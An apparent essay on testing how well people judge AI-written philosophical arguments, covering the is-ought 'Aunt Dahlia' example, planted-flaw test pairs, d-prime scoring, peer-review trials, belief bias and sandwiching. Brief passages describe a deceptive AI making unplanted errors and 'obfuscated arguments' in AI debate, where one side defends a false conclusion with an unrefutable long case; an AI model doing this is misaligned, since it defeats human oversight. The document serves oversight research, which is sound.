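# Designing tests of human ability to evaluate AI-generated philosophical reasoning

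## What it means to evaluate an AI's philosophical argument well

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write philosophy on request, such as an argument about free will, an objection to a moral theory, or a reply to that objection. Someone then has to judge whether the writing is good, and a test of human evaluators measures how well people do this. The person being tested is the evaluator, who judges items that each consist of one argument, one critique or a pair of arguments. The AI is only the source of these items.

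Testing how well people evaluate arguments is straightforward when the tester has an answer key. If a mathematician accepts a faulty proof, for example, others can demonstrate the mistake. Most philosophical questions have no answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) calls questions "conceptual" if they have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of settling them, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Its standard examples are questions about ethics, free will and consciousness, while the question of whether a given chemical causes cancer is not conceptual in this sense.

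Poor evaluation of AI's philosophical arguments could undermine human oversight of AI. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, developers use the grades to build better systems, and those systems grade their successors. Every later step depends on these first grades. If the philosophers reward arguments that only sound good, the next systems will learn to produce such arguments and to reward them in their successors. The research organisation Forethought, which published the essay, also interviewed Bentham's Bulldog about handing high-stakes decisions to AI and whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy. In another interview, Forethought asked the computer engineer Wei Dai whether the philosophical competence of leading systems will inevitably lag behind their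 coding, mathematics and science. If it does, a system's record in mathematics is no guide to the quality of its ethical reasoning, so people have to evaluate that reasoning directly.

### The Aunt Dahlia argument

Cooper and colleagues' dataset consists of short position texts, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. One position text attacks the thesis, usually credited to David Hume, that nobody can deduce a conclusion about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the thesis's slogan as "No-Ought-From-Is". The attack borrows its characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels and runs roughly as follows.

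1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, since its premises cannot both be true while its conclusion is false. Both premises also seem purely descriptive: one describes what a person thinks, and the other describes how often she is right. If both are purely descriptive, Hume's thesis is false.

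Critiques 1 and 3 in the dataset both concede that the argument is valid but deny that it gets from "is" to "ought". Critique 1 objects that premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'". Critique 3 objects that the argument works only if premise 2 means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. Three experts rated both critiques on a scale from 0 to 1, giving Critique 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 and Critique 3 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

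Critique 1 fails because premise 1 is descriptive. The critique sounds right because the word "ought" appears in the premise, but it appears only inside a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. The premise is true as long as she has that belief, so someone who thinks Bertie should stay away from Madeline can still accept it. In the same way, someone can accept "Tom believes that the earth is flat" without thinking that the earth is flat.

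We can check this by holding the facts about Aunt Dahlia's mind fixed and varying whether Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Premise 1 is true either way, but premise 2 is false if he ought not to marry her, because Aunt Dahlia then has at least one false belief. So the truth of premise 2 depends on a moral matter, and anyone who accepts it, knowing what she believes, has already accepted the conclusion.

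Toomas Karmo applied a test of this kind in 1988 to a similar argument, in which a man called Alfie, who says only true things, says that everyone ought to be sincere. Maitzen (1998) reports in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* that Karmo held the premise about Alfie's truthfulness to be ethical if and only if Alfie has in fact said something ethical. That condition explains much of the trap, since premise 2 contains no moral word and takes on moral content only when combined with premise 1. Charles Pigden gives a simpler parallel in *Substance, Content, Taxonomy and Consequence*. If John makes claims about frogs, the statement that John's claims are true is also about frogs.

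Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated Critique 1 at 0.9, one of its largest errors on the dataset. It noted in its written reasoning that premise 1 describes what someone believes, but in the same sentence concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the content of the belief. Newer models may well do better. The wrong answer is orderly, uses the right vocabulary, and praises the critique's insight. This matters for testing people, because an evaluator who consulted the answer could become more confident in the mistake. When evaluators make the same mistake as each other or as the AI, this shared error is hard to catch because everyone agrees.

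The three raters came from one project and may not represent the profession, and specialists still disagree about this family of arguments. Nelson (2007) notes in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* that Karmo credited the Alfie argument to Danny Mond, and that Nelson himself developed a similar one independently in 1995. Pigden was still answering Nelson's argument in a 2026 conference talk. He argued that on a "transparent" theory of truth (roughly, one on which calling a statement true adds nothing to asserting it), the "ought" in Nelson's premises is used as well as mentioned. This gives Critique 1 a little support. But the "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's belief matters to the argument only because premise 2 licenses the step from what she believes to what is the case, and Critique 1 doesn't discuss premise 2. A philosopher who sided with Nelson would presumably give Critique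 3 a score well below 1, but it is hard to see why they would score Critique 1 higher, since the case against Hume also needs premise 1 to be descriptive.

### Why arguments may be easier to judge than conclusions

It is much harder to tell whether Hume's thesis is true than whether Critique 1 is any good. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, lists eighteen defences of some form of the thesis, from Hume's own to one published in 2021, and then many philosophers who have rejected it in some form. Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe are on both lists. In a review of Russell's book, *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) holds that several carefully worded versions are provably true. Even a proof does not settle the question, because a critic can accept it and deny that the proven version captures what people were arguing about. Maitzen thinks that some moral conclusions do follow from non-moral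 premises, but he defends that view with a different derivation, which does not require him to think better of Critique 1.

Cooper and colleagues generalize this point, claiming that on philosophical issues people can evaluate arguments with less contention and subjectivity than conclusions. They add that evaluation gets easier when the argument comes with its context, and sometimes easier still when the evaluator judges one aspect at a time. The Aunt Dahlia example shows why this might be so. Judging Hume's thesis requires weighing every argument on either side, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas judging Critique 1 only requires reading three lines of text and deciding whether one sentence successfully criticizes them.

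They admit that the thesis is hard to justify in theory, but offer observations in its favour. Few large debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Their own raters also came to agree closely on how strong one critique was while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. Bentham's Bulldog makes the related claim that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, but whether that still holds for work above the judge's own level is an open question.

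The thesis has limits, and Aunt Dahlia is an easy case for it because the fault is logical. Suppose a third critic had replied that the conclusion is false because nobody ought to marry a person he does not love. To rate that reply, an evaluator has to take a view on the ethics of marriage, so judging the argument requires judging the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues had the same difficulty with critiques that simply deny a contentious view and with critiques that use an imagined case to provoke an intuition. Raters tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but their own intuitions still influenced the scores. A test built only from items like Aunt Dahlia would therefore miss some of what makes philosophical evaluation hard.

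### The abilities a test could target

An evaluator can go wrong over Aunt Dahlia in several ways, and the differences matter, because a single overall score would hide them.

The most basic ability is discrimination, which means telling better items from worse ones, as distinct from being generally harsh or lenient. An evaluator who gives Critique 1 a score of 0.2 and Critique 3 a score of 0.6 scores Critique 3 lower than the experts do but ranks the two correctly. Another who gives both 0.05 matches the experts on Critique 1, but the match is not evidence of discrimination, because someone who marks everything down would give the same score. Discrimination can be measured only by comparing an evaluator's scores across items of different quality.

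Locating the fault in an argument is harder than recognizing that it has one. An evaluator may sense a trick and correctly reject the argument, but wrongly place the fault in premise 1. A tester who asked only for the verdict would not notice this error.

A reader can also identify the faulty line but give the wrong reason. For example, someone might object to premise 2 because no aunt is infallible. That is true but irrelevant, because the argument is supposed to show that a moral conclusion can follow from descriptive premises, and it could show that even if Aunt Dahlia were wrong about nearly everything. Explaining a fault is therefore a separate ability from finding it, and a test of explanation has to ask for an answer in words and have someone grade it.

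Evaluators also differ in calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about forty-five of every fifty judgments they make with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. An evaluator who is wrongly persuaded by Critique 1 will probably ask a colleague if they are 55 per cent confident, but not if they are 99 per cent confident.

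A good evaluator also judges an argument apart from its conclusion. Critiques 1 and 3 both conclude that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought". An evaluator who marks by agreement will therefore give them the same score, high if she accepts Hume's thesis and low if she rejects it. Each of the three experts scored them at least 0.95 apart, a gap that agreement with the conclusion cannot explain. This makes such pairs very useful for testing evaluators. Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophers who grade AI systems should likewise mark the quality of the reasoning and not whether they like the answer, with the sensible exception that a sufficiently wild answer is some evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

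### Reliability and validity

The scores on any test of ability can fail in two ways. Reliability is how consistent judgments are across evaluators or occasions. The three experts' scores for Critique 1 are within 0.05 of one another, so reliability across evaluators is high, at least on that item. If one expert had rated it again a month later and given it 0.6, reliability across occasions would be poor, and nobody could tell which score reflected her ability.

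Validity is how far a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Scores can be consistent without being valid. For example, a person who misreads premise 1 the same way every time will give Critique 1 a 0.9 every time, and others who share that misreading will agree on the score.

A subtler failure of validity occurs when evaluators give the right scores for the wrong reasons. Critique 3 is more than three times as long as Critique 1, so an evaluator who always prefers the longer text gets this pair right without reading either. Cooper and colleagues suspect that their dataset has this weakness on a larger scale. The critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score highly "in meaningless ways", by picking up on length and style. They were concerned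 about AI judges, but people could use the same shortcut. Testers can prevent this only by including some items in which the better argument is shorter or more clumsily written.

### Who would take the tests, and what the scores are measured against

Philosophers are the obvious people to test, because they are the most likely graders of AI philosophy and their own commitments could bias their marks. Students are easier to recruit, but if Bentham's Bulldog is right that current models' answers are better than most undergraduates' and worse than doctoral students', many students would be judging work better than their own. Developers' staff are worth testing because they write the instructions for raters and decide which version of a model to release. Lay raters are also worth testing. They are people without special training whom developers hire to compare outputs, and their preferences can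 be used to train models.

The decisions that test scores would inform call for different abilities. A developer who only needs raters to pick the better of two replies can hire for that skill alone. Correcting a model's reasoning takes people who can find the fault and explain it. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer's approval before acting on an AI's moral advice needs the reviewer to be well calibrated, and must know on which topics that approval is unreliable. Researchers could also use the scores to determine whether AI assistance makes evaluators better or only more confident.

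Testing any of this requires a standard, which testers can get in four ways. They can plant a flaw, which means deliberately putting an error into an argument so that they know where it is. For example, they could rewrite Critique 3 so that it blames premise 1. They can use expert judgment, as in sandwiching, where less expert people with an AI's help try to match the judgments of a panel of specialists. They can ask evaluators to predict what experts will conclude some years from now, about Nelson's argument for instance, and score the predictions then. Or they can infer a standard from the responses themselves, as in blinded ranking, where evaluators rank arguments without knowing who or what wrote them and the tester looks for rankings that stay consistent across evaluators and occasions.

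## Asking evaluators to find planted flaws

Planted flaws let testers score an evaluator's answers without first settling a philosophical dispute. Each argument needs two versions, one intact and one with the planted flaw, because otherwise an evaluator who rejected everything would get full marks.

### Building a matched pair

Suppose an AI writes this short argument about moral disagreement.

1. If disagreement alone were enough to show that a question has no true answer, there would be no truth about the shape of the earth, because people once disagreed about it.
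2. There is a truth about the shape of the earth.
3. So disagreement alone is not enough to show that moral questions have no true answers.

The tester first asks specialists whether the argument is competent. They can judge it competent without believing in moral truth. For example, a moral sceptic can accept all three lines of the argument and reply that her case rests on how moral disagreement differs from disagreement about the earth.

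Next, the tester makes one small edit that breaks the argument, in this case by replacing line 3 with "So moral questions have true answers". This doesn't follow, because the premises show only that one argument against moral truth fails, and a better one might succeed.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs in much this way. They had a language model reconstruct experiments from published machine-learning papers, plan a flaw for each, and edit the text to introduce it. The median proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2 per cent of the text. They were testing AI models, but the method would also produce items for people. A pair is usable as long as the edit makes the experiment worse, so the original can have flaws of its own. Testers in philosophy also need to accept imperfect originals, since nearly every argument worth using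 has critics.

An edit can leave traces, such as a clumsy sentence that an evaluator notices without understanding the argument. Ebadian and colleagues had a model screen out pairs with unnatural prose or other giveaways. A tester could also make a harmless edit of the same size to the intact version, so that evaluators can't use signs of editing to identify the flawed one.

Other specialists then check that the edit broke the argument. For *Tampered ML*, people with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then read a description of the flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. Ebadian and colleagues estimated from these verdicts that 86 per cent of the full set was valid.

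In the first stage, checkers picked the original in only 59 per cent of pairs, although the sample leaned towards pairs that strong AI models had got wrong. They preferred the altered design in 73 pairs, and in 46 of those they called the flaw valid after reading about it. They may have seen what they had missed, or deferred to a plausible explanation. When checkers had picked the original unaided, they called the flaw valid 93 per cent of the time and never called it invalid. Philosophers are good at producing plausible explanations, so testers in philosophy should keep only items whose flaw some specialists find without help, and drop those on which the specialists disagree.

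*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) relied more heavily on experts to write the flaws. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. For the science questions, GPT-4 drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer, and experts, most of them with doctorates, tried to make the errors more subtle. The errors had to be able to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, but each solution also needed a clear first error that other experts would recognise. The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts. For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 corrupted 187 expert solutions, and 95 usable questions remained after the team checked the results by hand. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably write better drafts, but people would still have to check them.

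Finally, the tester mixes intact and broken versions into two booklets. Each argument appears intact in one booklet and broken in the other, and each booklet has equal numbers of both. Nobody sees both versions of an argument, because comparing them would expose the edit. Side-by-side comparison also seems easier. Every AI model that Ebadian and colleagues tested both ways did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored proposals one at a time. People may not show the same gap, but in practice someone reviewing an AI's argument has only one version.

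### Flaws that testers can plant

Six kinds of flaw are common enough in philosophy to be worth planting.

- Equivocation, in which a word or phrase changes meaning partway through: "Everyone acts on their own desires. Acting on your own desires is selfish. So everyone is selfish." The first sentence covers any desire a person has, but the second is plausible only for desires for one's own benefit.
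- A hidden premise, which the argument needs but does not state: "Fish feel pain, so it is wrong to eat them." This needs a further claim, such as that it is wrong to eat anything that feels pain.
- Question-begging, in which a premise assumes the conclusion: "Executions are unjust, because no just state would put anyone to death."
- Shifted scope, in which "every" and "some" trade places: "Every event has a cause, so some one thing is the cause of every event."
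- A misstated opponent: "Utilitarians count only the happiness of the majority, so they would ignore a suffering minority." Utilitarians count everyone's happiness.
- A conclusion stronger than the premises: "The argument from design fails, so there is no God."

Shifted scope is the safest flaw to plant, because a counterexample proves the mistake. For example, it is true that everyone has a mother but false that someone is everyone's mother. An overstrong conclusion is nearly as safe if it goes far beyond the premises, as when an argument infers atheism from the failure of one argument for God. If it goes only slightly beyond them, specialists will disagree about how much the premises support. Misstating an opponent's view causes little trouble if the item includes the opponent's own words, as Cooper and colleagues' items do by printing the position text with each critique. Whether equivocation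 is safe to plant depends on the word or phrase. Most philosophers will distinguish the two senses of "own desires", but they have long argued over whether "could have done otherwise" has more than one sense.

Hidden premises are harder to plant, because nearly all arguments in ordinary prose leave something unstated. Deleting a premise breaks an argument only if readers would not supply it themselves, and a vegetarian may supply a missing premise about fish without noticing. Question-begging is also hard to plant, because an argument that assumes its conclusion is still valid and philosophers disagree about when circularity is a fault. Some think, for example, that we may rely on our senses to show that our senses are reliable. The checkers for *Tampered ML* had the same problem with machine learning experiments. In most of the pairs they rejected, they agreed that the edit had changed the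 experiment but not that it had made it clearly worse.

### Scoring hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception and memory, separates discrimination from harshness by combining two rates. The hit rate is the share of broken arguments that an evaluator calls flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact arguments that the same evaluator calls flawed. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between them after a conversion:

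d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, about 84 per cent into 1 and about 16 per cent into −1. An evaluator who flags broken and intact arguments equally often has a d′ of 0, however many flaws they catch. Here are three imaginary evaluators.

| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
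|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 70% | 1.282 | 0.524 | 0.76 |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 0.524 | −0.524 | 1.05 |
| Cora | 90% | 59% | 1.282 | 0.228 | 1.05 |

Ana catches more flaws than Ben, but only because she flags most of what she reads. Ben is better at telling broken arguments from intact ones. Cora discriminates as well as Ben does but is much harsher. On a test with equal numbers of broken and intact arguments, Ben would get 70 per cent right and Cora about 65 per cent, so a tester who compared percentages would wrongly conclude that Ben discriminates better. The midpoint of the two z values measures harshness separately from discrimination, and is 0.90 for Ana, 0.75 for Cora and 0 for Ben.

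The formula for d′ uses the function z, which is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, so testers adjust perfect scores slightly, for example by treating 20 hits out of 20 as 20.5 out of 21. The formula also works properly only if broken arguments vary about as much as intact ones in how flawed they seem to the evaluator. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) found that this condition fitted data from 22 studies in which people judged short logical arguments. It may not hold for longer philosophical arguments, where flaws range from glaring to nearly invisible.

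### Credit for locating and explaining the flaw

A hit shows only that the evaluator rejected a flawed argument. Recchia and colleagues therefore separately scored whether the evaluator identified the same error as the expert.

Ebadian and colleagues used a finer scale to grade the reasons that AI models gave for their choices, and it would also suit people. To earn the top grade, an evaluator must identify the right part of the text, say what is wrong with it, and explain why that matters. For the broken argument about moral disagreement, this would mean pointing to line 3 and explaining that defeating one argument against moral truth does not establish moral truth. An evaluator who picks the right part but gives a different reason, such as that line 3 is false because morality is a matter of taste, gets a lower grade. The two remaining grades are for finding a different but genuine flaw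 and for finding none.

None of the 8,781 model answers that Ebadian and colleagues graded identified a genuine flaw other than the planted one. Philosophers would probably find such flaws quite often, because even a competent argument usually has a contestable premise. The tester should send these answers to the specialists who checked the item. If the extra flaw is real and also appears in the intact version, the tester can no longer count objections to that version as false alarms, and has to repair or drop the pair.

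### What happened when a journal tested its reviewers

The medical journal *BMJ* tested its own reviewers with planted errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. The 2004 paper reports 609 reviewers, while *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), a second report on the study by Schroter, Black and colleagues, reports 607. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

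Individual scores varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so some reviewers found none or almost none while others found five or more. Two researchers scored the reviews separately, without knowing who had written them, by counting the major errors each one mentioned. Their counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with only 0.65 when two editors rated the reviews' overall quality. So graders can at least score a test of planted errors consistently.

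The trial also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day-long workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. On the third paper, about six months later, the averages were 3.37 for the home-study group, 3.18 for the workshop group and 2.71 for the control group. These differences were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and for the number of comparisons.

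The effect on recommendations lasted longer. In the home-study group, 92 per cent recommended rejecting the second paper and 91 per cent the third, against 76 and 74 per cent in the control group. But every paper was full of errors, so rejection was always the right answer, and the trial cannot show whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. The trained groups named more of the planted errors in the second paper, which suggests some real improvement, but reviewers who raise more complaints of every kind will also name more planted errors by chance. If half the reviewers had received versions without the planted errors, comparing the groups' false-alarm rates would have answered the question.

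Other trials give little reason to expect much from short courses. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) gave trainee neurologists papers with ten planted errors each and assigned mentors to half of the trainees. The mentored trainees were more likely to say that they now understood research methods better, but they did not write better reviews or do significantly better on a test of knowledge. Evaluators' own reports of whether a course, or an AI assistant, has improved their work may therefore be misleading.

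Counting the errors an evaluator finds can also underestimate their ability. In another *BMJ* study, the editor Richard Smith put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of the reviewers, Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, disputed Smith's conclusions in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Her low count was therefore weak evidence of her ability. Planting a single flaw in each item mostly avoids this problem, because an evaluator who stops after finding it loses no credit.

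Greenhalgh's other complaint, which is harder to answer, was that the journal treated reviewing as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgment. This applies even more to philosophy, where an argument can be free of errors and still be shallow or beside the point. A test that uses planted flaws cannot measure whether an evaluator notices that.

### Measuring belief bias

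Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists measure it with short logical arguments that are valid or invalid and have believable or unbelievable conclusions. In the 1983 experiment that made this design standard, one argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. Trippas and colleagues give the proportions of people who accepted each kind of argument.

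| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% accepted | 46% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 92% accepted | 8% accepted |

People accepted invalid arguments exactly as often as valid ones when the conclusions were believable, which is a d′ of 0, but d′ was about 1.3 when the conclusions were unbelievable. Trippas and colleagues pooled the 22 studies, which had 993 participants, and found that believable conclusions made people more willing to accept both valid and invalid arguments but did not generally change how well they told the two apart. Many psychologists had thought, based on results like the first, that people reason better when they dislike an argument's conclusion. The pattern varied with people's reasoning ability, so a tester should calculate both d′ and willingness to accept arguments for each evaluator.

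To apply the design to philosophy, a tester needs the same flaw in arguments for opposite conclusions. For example, the tester could pair "The argument from design fails, so there is no God" with "The argument from evil fails, so there is a God". The intact versions conclude only that the failed argument gives us no reason to believe its conclusion. The tester also asks evaluators what they believe about God, preferably after the test so that the question does not alert them. An atheist who accepts the first flawed argument and rejects the second has judged the same flaw inconsistently.

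Suppose that, over many such items, an atheist flags 50 per cent of broken arguments and 10 per cent of intact ones when she agrees with the conclusion. When she disagrees, she flags 90 and 50 per cent. Her d′ is 1.28 in both cases, so she tells broken arguments from intact ones equally well. But her harshness rises from −0.64 when she agrees to 0.64 when she disagrees, and she misses half of the broken arguments for atheism. An organisation that used her to check arguments about religion would want to know this, but could not learn it from her overall score.

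Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, measured a similar bias in individuals. They asked 446 Germans in one study and 1,359 in another to judge claims about climate and migration as true or false. They then compared each person's d′ on claims where the correct answer suited the left with their d′ on claims where it suited the right. Bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, and people who were biased on one topic were moderately likely to be biased on the other. The participants were members of the public judging factual claims, so the results may not carry over to philosophers judging arguments. But the results suggest testers should measure bias directly rather than assume knowledgeable people are free of it.

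EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial that provides some direct evidence about specialists. In the trial, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had a positive result or made no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although these were identical.

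Results from *FindTheFlaws* suggest that a correct conclusion can make bad reasoning harder to spot, even when the subject isn't political or religious. Programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. They correctly identified the problem in flawed arguments about 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 26 per cent of the time when the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Recchia and colleagues caution that skilled programmers also disagreed with each other about these items, so some of the difficulty may have been due to ambiguity.

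### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Testers can only plant flaws that they can think of and that specialists can confirm. The mistakes that matter most in AI-written philosophy may be ones that specialists overlook, and the checking process excludes them. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial and that a deceptive AI might make different errors. A high score could therefore show little more than that an evaluator is good at finding textbook fallacies.

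The best reply is to include errors that nobody planted. For one part of *FindTheFlaws*, AI models wrote 452 arguments on law, surgery and Lojban, half of them for wrong answers, and specialists reviewed them sentence by sentence. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed only if two reviewers both objected to it. If only one did, it counted as ambiguous, as happened with a fifth of the 2,383 sentences on surgery. Philosophers would probably disagree about more sentences than surgeons did. This matters because, with natural errors, the tester no longer knows the answer and has to rely on expert agreement. But the tester can still make a matched pair by repairing the flawed sentence to produce the intact version.

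In the medical part of the same project, each item was an AI's answer to a difficult exam question, and any errors were the AI's own. A clinician called 44 per cent of the flawed answers and 8 per cent of the correct ones flawed, which gives a d′ of about 1.26. The clinician distinguished flawed answers from correct ones better than Ana, Ben or Cora did, but was lenient and so missed more than half of the flawed ones. The clinician identified the error in about 34 per cent of the flawed answers that were scored for this.

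Testers could also use published mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues mention a set of tests called SPOT, which uses errors from scientific papers that were corrected or retracted. Philosophers rarely retract papers, but they sometimes concede in print that a critic has found a mistake, and testers could collect those cases. If evaluators who do well on planted flaws also do well on natural ones, planted flaws are an adequate and easier substitute. Otherwise, planted-flaw scores are weak evidence of how people will handle real AI output.

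#### Arguments with no single error to find

A long argument can fail even though every step is reasonable. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. An evaluator who looks for a faulty line will not find one, but still should not believe the conclusion on the basis of this argument.

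Testers can turn this into a matched pair by changing only the last line, from a claim that the conclusion is worth taking seriously (the intact version) to a claim that it is almost certainly true (the broken version). The evaluator has to weigh the whole argument to see why the change matters. Testers should therefore give credit for explaining how the doubts add up, not for naming a weak step. This works only if specialists agree that the support is far too weak for near certainty, so testers need long chains with clearly uncertain steps.

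Another difficulty is that an argument may contain an error that nobody can find. In 2020, Barnes and colleagues described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a debate between two AIs, one side may build a long, complicated case for a false conclusion, and its opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. Recchia and colleagues list this as one reason debates could become less reliable as questions get harder.

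Planting an error helps with long arguments because the tester knows where it is even if nobody else can find it. A tester could put the same error into arguments of five, twenty and eighty steps, have specialists confirm it by reading the relevant step alone, and measure how quickly d′ falls with length. This would show at what length an evaluator's approval stops being good evidence that the argument is sound. It would not test arguments that an AI has deliberately made obscure, because adding steps only crudely imitates that.

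#### Evaluators who know they are hunting for faults

People read differently when they expect a mistake. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers looked up the test papers and found they came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed the papers were good, while others realised what the journal had done and looked harder for errors.

The clinicians who annotated the medical items for *FindTheFlaws* provide a rough test of whether warning evaluators to expect errors changes their judgements. Before the last 170 of the 319 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the AI got only 20 per cent of such questions right. The clinician who answered every question agreed with the AI on 69 per cent of the earlier questions and 58 per cent of the later ones, and matched the official answers more often after the warning. The other clinicians, who shared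 the questions between them, showed no change. The earlier and later questions were different, so the warning may not explain even the one clinician's improvement.

A warning that only makes evaluators harsher will raise hits and false alarms together and leave d′ roughly unchanged, which is one more reason to include intact arguments. But a warning can also make people read more carefully, which raises d′ itself, and then the test will overstate how well they do in ordinary work. Ebadian and colleagues found a similar effect in two AI models they tested on difficult pairs of designs. Both models chose correctly more often when told that one of the designs contained a deliberate flaw, and more often still when told what type of flaw it was.

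Testers can reduce the problem by telling evaluators, truthfully, that many of the arguments are sound, and by asking for a general assessment before asking about errors. A developer could go further and slip test items into its raters' normal work, with their prior consent. Greenhalgh reviewed her paper under similar conditions, since she did not know it was part of an experiment. If most arguments in the raters' normal work are sound, flawed test items should also be rare, so it will take much longer to collect enough of them to score any one person.

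## Comparing AI-assisted evaluators with an expert panel

Planted flaws test evaluators only on mistakes that someone thought of in advance. To find out how well people judge whatever an AI writes, a tester can have specialists judge the same items and use their verdicts as the standard. In a version of this called sandwiching, the evaluators know less than the specialists but have an AI to help them, and the tester measures how much closer the help brings them to the specialists' judgments.

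### Origins of sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) as a way for researchers to practise supervising AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on a great deal of medical text, but someone with no medical knowledge couldn't tell whether its health advice was the best it could give. In sandwiching, researchers choose a task at which an AI is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who barely know French try to train an English–French translation model to the standard bilingual people would reach.

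*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. In the design, the less expert participants get no help from the experts, not even written materials, and the experts only judge the result at the end. The paper's own trial was simpler and used existing answer keys instead of experts. Two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. One group had specialised exam questions, and the other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. The assisted participants beat the chatbot by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

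Those results leave out one participant from each group. Without help, these two scored 84 and 89 per cent, while the others in their groups scored 57 and 49 per cent. They also scored higher than the AI, so they did not qualify as the less capable evaluators that a sandwiching test requires.

Cotra and Bowman wanted to use people to test methods of supervising AI. The same set-up can test the people if the tester keeps the AI and the type of help fixed and compares evaluators.

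### A version for philosophy

Suppose the items are critiques like the two about Aunt Dahlia, each printed with the argument it attacks. The evaluators could be philosophy students, or philosophers who work on something else, and the panel would be people who publish on Hume's thesis. The AI should be better at judging critiques than the evaluators and worse than the panel. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, which suggests that a current model could meet this requirement. But that ranking is based on the models' writing, so the tester needs a pilot to check how well the AI judges critiques. A newer model may judge them as well as the specialists do, in which case its disagreements with the panel would be poor evidence that it had made a mistake.

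The simplest help is open questioning, in which the evaluator chats with the AI and can ask for its verdict, an explanation or a reply to a doubt. An AI critic lists the weaknesses it finds in an item but leaves the verdict to the evaluator. In a debate, one copy of the AI argues that the critique succeeds, another argues that it fails, and the evaluator decides between them. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. With Critique 1, one debater would point to the "ought" in premise 1, and the other could reply that the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. This exchange would show that distinction to an evaluator who would otherwise have missed it.

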